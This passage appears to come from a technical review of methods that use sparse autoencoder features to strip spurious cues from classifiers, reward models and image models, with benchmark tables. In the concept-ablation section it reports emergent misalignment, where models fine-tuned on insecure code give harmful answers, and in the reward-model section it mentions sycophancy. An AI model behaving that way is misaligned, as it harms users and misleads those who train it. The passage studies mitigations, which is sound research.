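SHIFT estimates the effects of features with repeated gradient calculations through the language model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace these with a regression on one layer. Their method, CircuitLasso, averages each sparse feature over a biography and trains a linear classifier on the averages, minimising

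prediction loss + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. The penalty pushes most weights towards zero. A person then reviews the features with the largest weights and sets those related to gender to zero.

Unlike in SHIFT, the classifier takes only the sparse features as input, so gender information in the autoencoder's error can't reach it. Setting feature i to zero changes the classifier's score by exactly −wᵢzᵢ, where wᵢ is the classifier's weight on the feature and zᵢ is the feature's average activation.

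Yin and colleagues tested both methods on the nurse and professor biographies with three language models, the largest of which Marks and colleagues had not used.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected by SHIFT | 49 | 65 | 71 |
| Features selected by CircuitLasso | 41 | 55 | 59 |
| SHIFT's runtime | 258 s | 371 s | 908 s |
| CircuitLasso's runtime | 37 s | 47 s | 107 s |

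CircuitLasso ran seven to eight times faster than SHIFT, but these runtimes exclude the time a person spends reviewing features. If each feature takes one minute to review, the total time on Gemma-2-9B is about 86 minutes with SHIFT and 61 with CircuitLasso. Nearly half of that 25-minute difference comes from CircuitLasso's shorter list of features to review.

The next table gives accuracy on balanced biographies, in per cent. Each cell shows profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

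| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
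| Balanced training | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

The two sparse-feature methods are about equally accurate. SHIFT's figures for Pythia match those Marks and colleagues published, but the number of features differs from the 67 they listed, so the accuracy and the runtime may come from different runs. Refitting the classifier matters far more than the choice between the methods. On Gemma-2-2B, it raises worst-group accuracy from about 50% or less to more than 92%.

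The advantage of sparse features over concept bottleneck probing, which needs no autoencoder, disappeared on the largest model. The worst-group accuracy of concept bottleneck probing was 21 points below that of retrained CircuitLasso on Pythia, 6 points below on Gemma-2-2B, and equal on Gemma-2-9B. All three strong methods also matched balanced training on Gemma-2-9B, so this task cannot be used to rank them on that model.

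CircuitLasso may work less well on harder tasks. If two sparse features carry the same cue, the penalty tends to put all the weight on the stronger one, so a reviewer may never see the other. Retraining could then make the classifier rely on the unseen feature. The classifiers showed little sign of this, since their gender accuracy after retraining was between 50.5% and 52.8%, where 50% is ideal.

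### Penalising weights that align with unintended features

A classifier may recover a removed feature's information from related features. Wu, Yu and colleagues therefore combine removal with a penalty in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (2025). They train an autoencoder with 65,536 features on activations from the language model Mistral-7B, then train it further on the task's texts. They use GPT-4o-mini to summarise the ten text spans that most activate each feature and to judge, following written guidelines, whether the feature is relevant to the task. They treat a feature as unintended if its meaning is clear but not definitely relevant.

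The classifier is a logistic regression with weights θ. Training minimises

ordinary loss + β Σⱼ |θ · uⱼ|,

where the uⱼ are the directions of the unintended features, and the ordinary loss uses activations from which those features have already been subtracted. With u = (0.6, 0.8), the weights θ = (2, 1) give a penalty of 2β, while θ = (2, −1.5) give none.

This is closely related to the explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues, but the marked inputs are sparse features instead of pixels. The classifier's score is θ · x, so its derivative along u is θ · u. Because the score is linear, this slope is the same everywhere. The classifier therefore can't satisfy the penalty at the training points and still respond strongly to the feature between them, as a deep network can.

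Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, without labels for any spurious feature. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for toxic requests and diagnoses, and accuracy for chatbot answers. "General method" is the best result from standard techniques that don't use sparse features, such as penalising large weights.

| Task | Early stopping | General method | Removal only | Removal and penalty |
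|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests | 41.0 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Choosing the preferred chatbot answer | 69.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Diagnosing a disease from a conversation | 63.2 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

Removing the features without the penalty brought no clear gain on any task, although refitting after removal worked very well on the biographies. One likely reason is that gender was a single cue with easily recognised features, while on these tasks the judge had to sort through a whole dictionary of loosely relevant ones.

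It is less certain that the penalty works by targeting the right features. Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the judge marks many more directions than that, only θ = 0 will be orthogonal to all of them, and the penalty will act partly as a general penalty on large weights. General methods already achieved much of the gain in choosing chatbot answers. In their ablation study, Wu and colleagues tested leaving out the penalty and the autoencoder's extra training, but they did not test penalising randomly chosen features. Shrestha and colleagues' results with random image regions show why that control matters.

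The chatbot task is the closest of these experiments to the case Marks and colleagues had in mind. The classifier is a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots. Wu and colleagues trained it on one collection of human preferences and tested it on 2,985 pairs from another, RewardBench. The 3.4-point gain over early stopping shows that it generalised better, but the test didn't separate pleasing answers from good ones, so we can't tell whether the model stopped rewarding answers for merely pleasing the rater. None of the other experiments described here tests an abstract cue such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

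### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove unwanted concepts while fine-tuning a language model. They find candidate directions in its activations with sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, and a person judges which ones represent concepts that the model should not use for the task. They project those directions out of the activations during training, and the fine-tuned model then runs without any ablation.

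The reason this can have a lasting effect is easiest to see for one linear part of the network. Suppose it computes w · h from the activations h, and v is an unwanted direction of length 1. During fine-tuning it receives

h′ = h − v(v · h)

instead. The gradient of w · h′ with respect to w is h′, which is at right angles to v, so an ordinary gradient step can't change how strongly w responds to v. Fine-tuning has to reduce the loss in some other way, and the network's old use of v remains available for other tasks. The guarantee doesn't extend to directions that carry similar information but that nobody has marked.

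The main test of concept ablation was on emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Models fine-tuned with concept ablation gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as models fine-tuned normally on the same data, and did no worse on the training task. Unlike the biography classifiers, these models had to generate text after the repair, so the experiment is better evidence that the idea extends beyond simple classification. Concept ablation also worked on two other fine-tuning tasks.

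### Image classifiers with a few labelled examples

For images, a small number of labels can replace the person's judgement. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before an image classifier's last layer. They use the labelled images to calculate each feature's correlation with the presence of the cue. They then set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the activations, and pass them to the unchanged last layer.

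The table compares this with deep feature reweighting (DFR) and with training on equal-sized groups (subsetting). It gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 25 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups.

| Data and network | Original | Sparse features (25 / 200) | DFR (25 / 200) | Subsetting (25 / 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 / 58.9 | 47.0 / 66.1 | 45.2 / 66.5 |
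| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.9 / 74.8 | 20.6 / 73.0 | 27.7 / 58.1 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 / 50.3 | 58.4 / 57.0 | 53.1 / 72.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 83.3 / 83.6 | 78.4 / 83.4 | 59.0 / 76.2 |

With 25 images per group, sparse-feature removal performed best in three of the four cases, by a wide margin for skin lesions on ResNet50. On ResNet50, more labels barely improved sparse-feature removal, while DFR came within two points of it. Each test group had only 100 images, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance. On AlexNet, an older and weaker network, both retraining methods did better with 200 images per group. Ahsan and colleagues note that results were most consistent when specific sparse features clearly encoded the cue, as in ResNet50 on skin lesions.

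DFR also did much better on Waterbirds in Kirichenko and colleagues' own tests, though their network and settings differed.

One version of the method needs labelled images from only one class, and it gives the most useful result for a developer with an empty group. With 25 benign lesions that had a coloured patch and 25 that did not, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.3% on ResNet50, almost the same as with all four groups. DFR would also need images of cancers with patches. Ahsan and colleagues didn't compare their method with projecting out a single concept direction, which needs the same labels but no autoencoder, so their results support repairs inside the model more than they support sparse features in particular.

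They also found that accuracy stayed roughly level until they had muted more than 70% of the sparse features. They took this as a sign that the method is robust, but many of those features may have been inactive or redundant.

### Repairing CLIP without labels

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use no labelled images. Their method, DIAL, is for models such as CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The user supplies only the names of the spurious features, such as "male" and "female". DIAL works in four steps:

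1. CLIP itself sorts the images into those that match the name and those that don't.
2. Each sparse feature gets a score, the difference between its average activations in the two sets multiplied by its cosine similarity with CLIP's representation of the name.
3. An algorithm picks out images that are unusual for their predicted class, since these are more likely to be victims of the cue.
4. DIAL projects the directions of the highest-scoring features out of the representations of those images.

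A variant, DIAL+, needs no names. It looks for sparse features whose removal changes the predicted class most often among the unusual images.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The results are for the larger of the two main CLIP versions tested, except on the medical images, where a medical version was used. TIE is a competing method that uses labels for the spurious feature on each image.

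| Dataset | Original | DIAL | DIAL+ | TIE (uses labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Celebrity faces | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| Satellite images | 18.1 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| Skin lesions | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 |

The gains are large on three datasets and small on the other two. The COVID-19 figures match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, so the improvement may come from a single X-ray. On Waterbirds with the smaller CLIP, DIAL reached only 52.8% and DIAL+ 42.3%, up from 41.4% before repair. Averaging several text descriptions of each class, which needs no autoencoder, reached 60.3%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture.

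The paper compares DIAL only with other methods that leave CLIP untrained. In a rough comparison with DFR, which used group labels and different networks, DIAL comes close to DFR's worst-group accuracy on the celebrity faces but is about 24 points below it on Waterbirds. DIAL also isn't entirely automatic, because the ranges it searches for its settings vary with the dataset and the model.

In their tests, projecting out the features' directions also worked much better than setting the features to zero. They suggest that projection also removes related features that nobody selected, though it can damage intended features that point in similar directions.

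### How much a single feature matters

A sparse feature can have a recognisable meaning and still have little effect by itself. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a network to recognise 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. He then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last feature layer. He chose eight features that mostly responded to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 image patches that activated each one most.

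Blurring the area around these patches changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% when he blurred a random area of the same image. Suppressing the sparse feature everywhere in the image changed no predictions and lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average, while blurring lowered it by 4.5. The comparison is uneven, since blurring an area removes everything in it, not just one feature. But it suggests that the network's predictions depended on several features.

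These were intended features, and Sharma did not ablate them in groups. A spurious feature could be more concentrated, as the coloured patches apparently were in ResNet50. But ablating a single sparse feature for a watermark may not stop the network from using the watermark. SHIFT, for example, ablated 55 features to remove gender from Pythia.

Many tools for selecting features rank them by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour, but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such a ranking can't generally determine what an ablation will do. The argument resembles the one about ambiguous training sets. Suppose that features a and b always have equal activations in the available texts. A model whose output is a and a model whose output is b will then produce the same data, so every correlation will be the same for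 both. But ablating b changes only the second model's output.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first for the task barely changed this probability, while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four combinations of model and autoencoder, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where it had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe were right in only 17–35%, which is worse than chance.

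This supports SHIFT's use of gradients to list features. The problem is less serious for CircuitLasso and the SCR benchmark, where a linear classifier takes the sparse features or the reconstructed activations as input, so its weights directly give their effect on its score. Ahsan and colleagues select features by correlation alone, so some of the features they mute may have no influence on the classifier.

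### Whether another autoencoder would give the same repair

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different dictionaries. A repair that depends on accidents of one training run would be hard to reproduce or check. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, training five autoencoders in each of three settings. He paired each feature with a feature of another autoencoder so that the directions in each pair agreed as closely as possible overall, then ablated the two separately. If the ablations change the model's output by δ₁ and δ₂, the error is

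‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / ‖δ₁‖²,

summed over 500 images. He counted an ablation as carrying over if the error was at most 0.25. A second ablation with the same direction but half the effect would just pass.

| Setting | Pairs that carry over | Features that carry over to all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 57% |

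No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or gave the second autoencoder random directions, so the agreement is not accidental. The least sparse autoencoders, with about 552 features active at a time, had the lowest share. All of them were trained on only 4,000 images, and larger training sets might give more consistent features.

Similar directions were not enough for an ablation to carry over. Li shows that the difference between what two features add at the edited layer is

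1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ the similarity of their activation patterns across the images, and r the ratio of their overall activation strengths. With r = 1, c = 0.97 and ρ = 0.95, this is 0.16. If ρ falls to 0.6 because the features respond to different parts of the images, it rises to 0.84. Using a cutoff of 0.25, this cheap calculation wrongly predicted the outcome for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in any setting.

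A feature without a counterpart might have split into several features in the other autoencoder, but combining features rarely helped. The best weighted combination of the second autoencoder's features raised the number of successful pairs from 304 to 345 in the first setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third.

A repair usually removes a group of features, and groups may be more stable than their members. Gerasimov and others, cited by Li, found that the spaces spanned by several features recurred across training runs even when single features did not. Brzozowski and Chung found that aligned training made dictionaries more similar across runs. But Li tested single features and did not try to remove a spurious cue. A developer can check a repair by repeating it with a second autoencoder and comparing the two repairs on disambiguating data, though this doubles the number of features to review.
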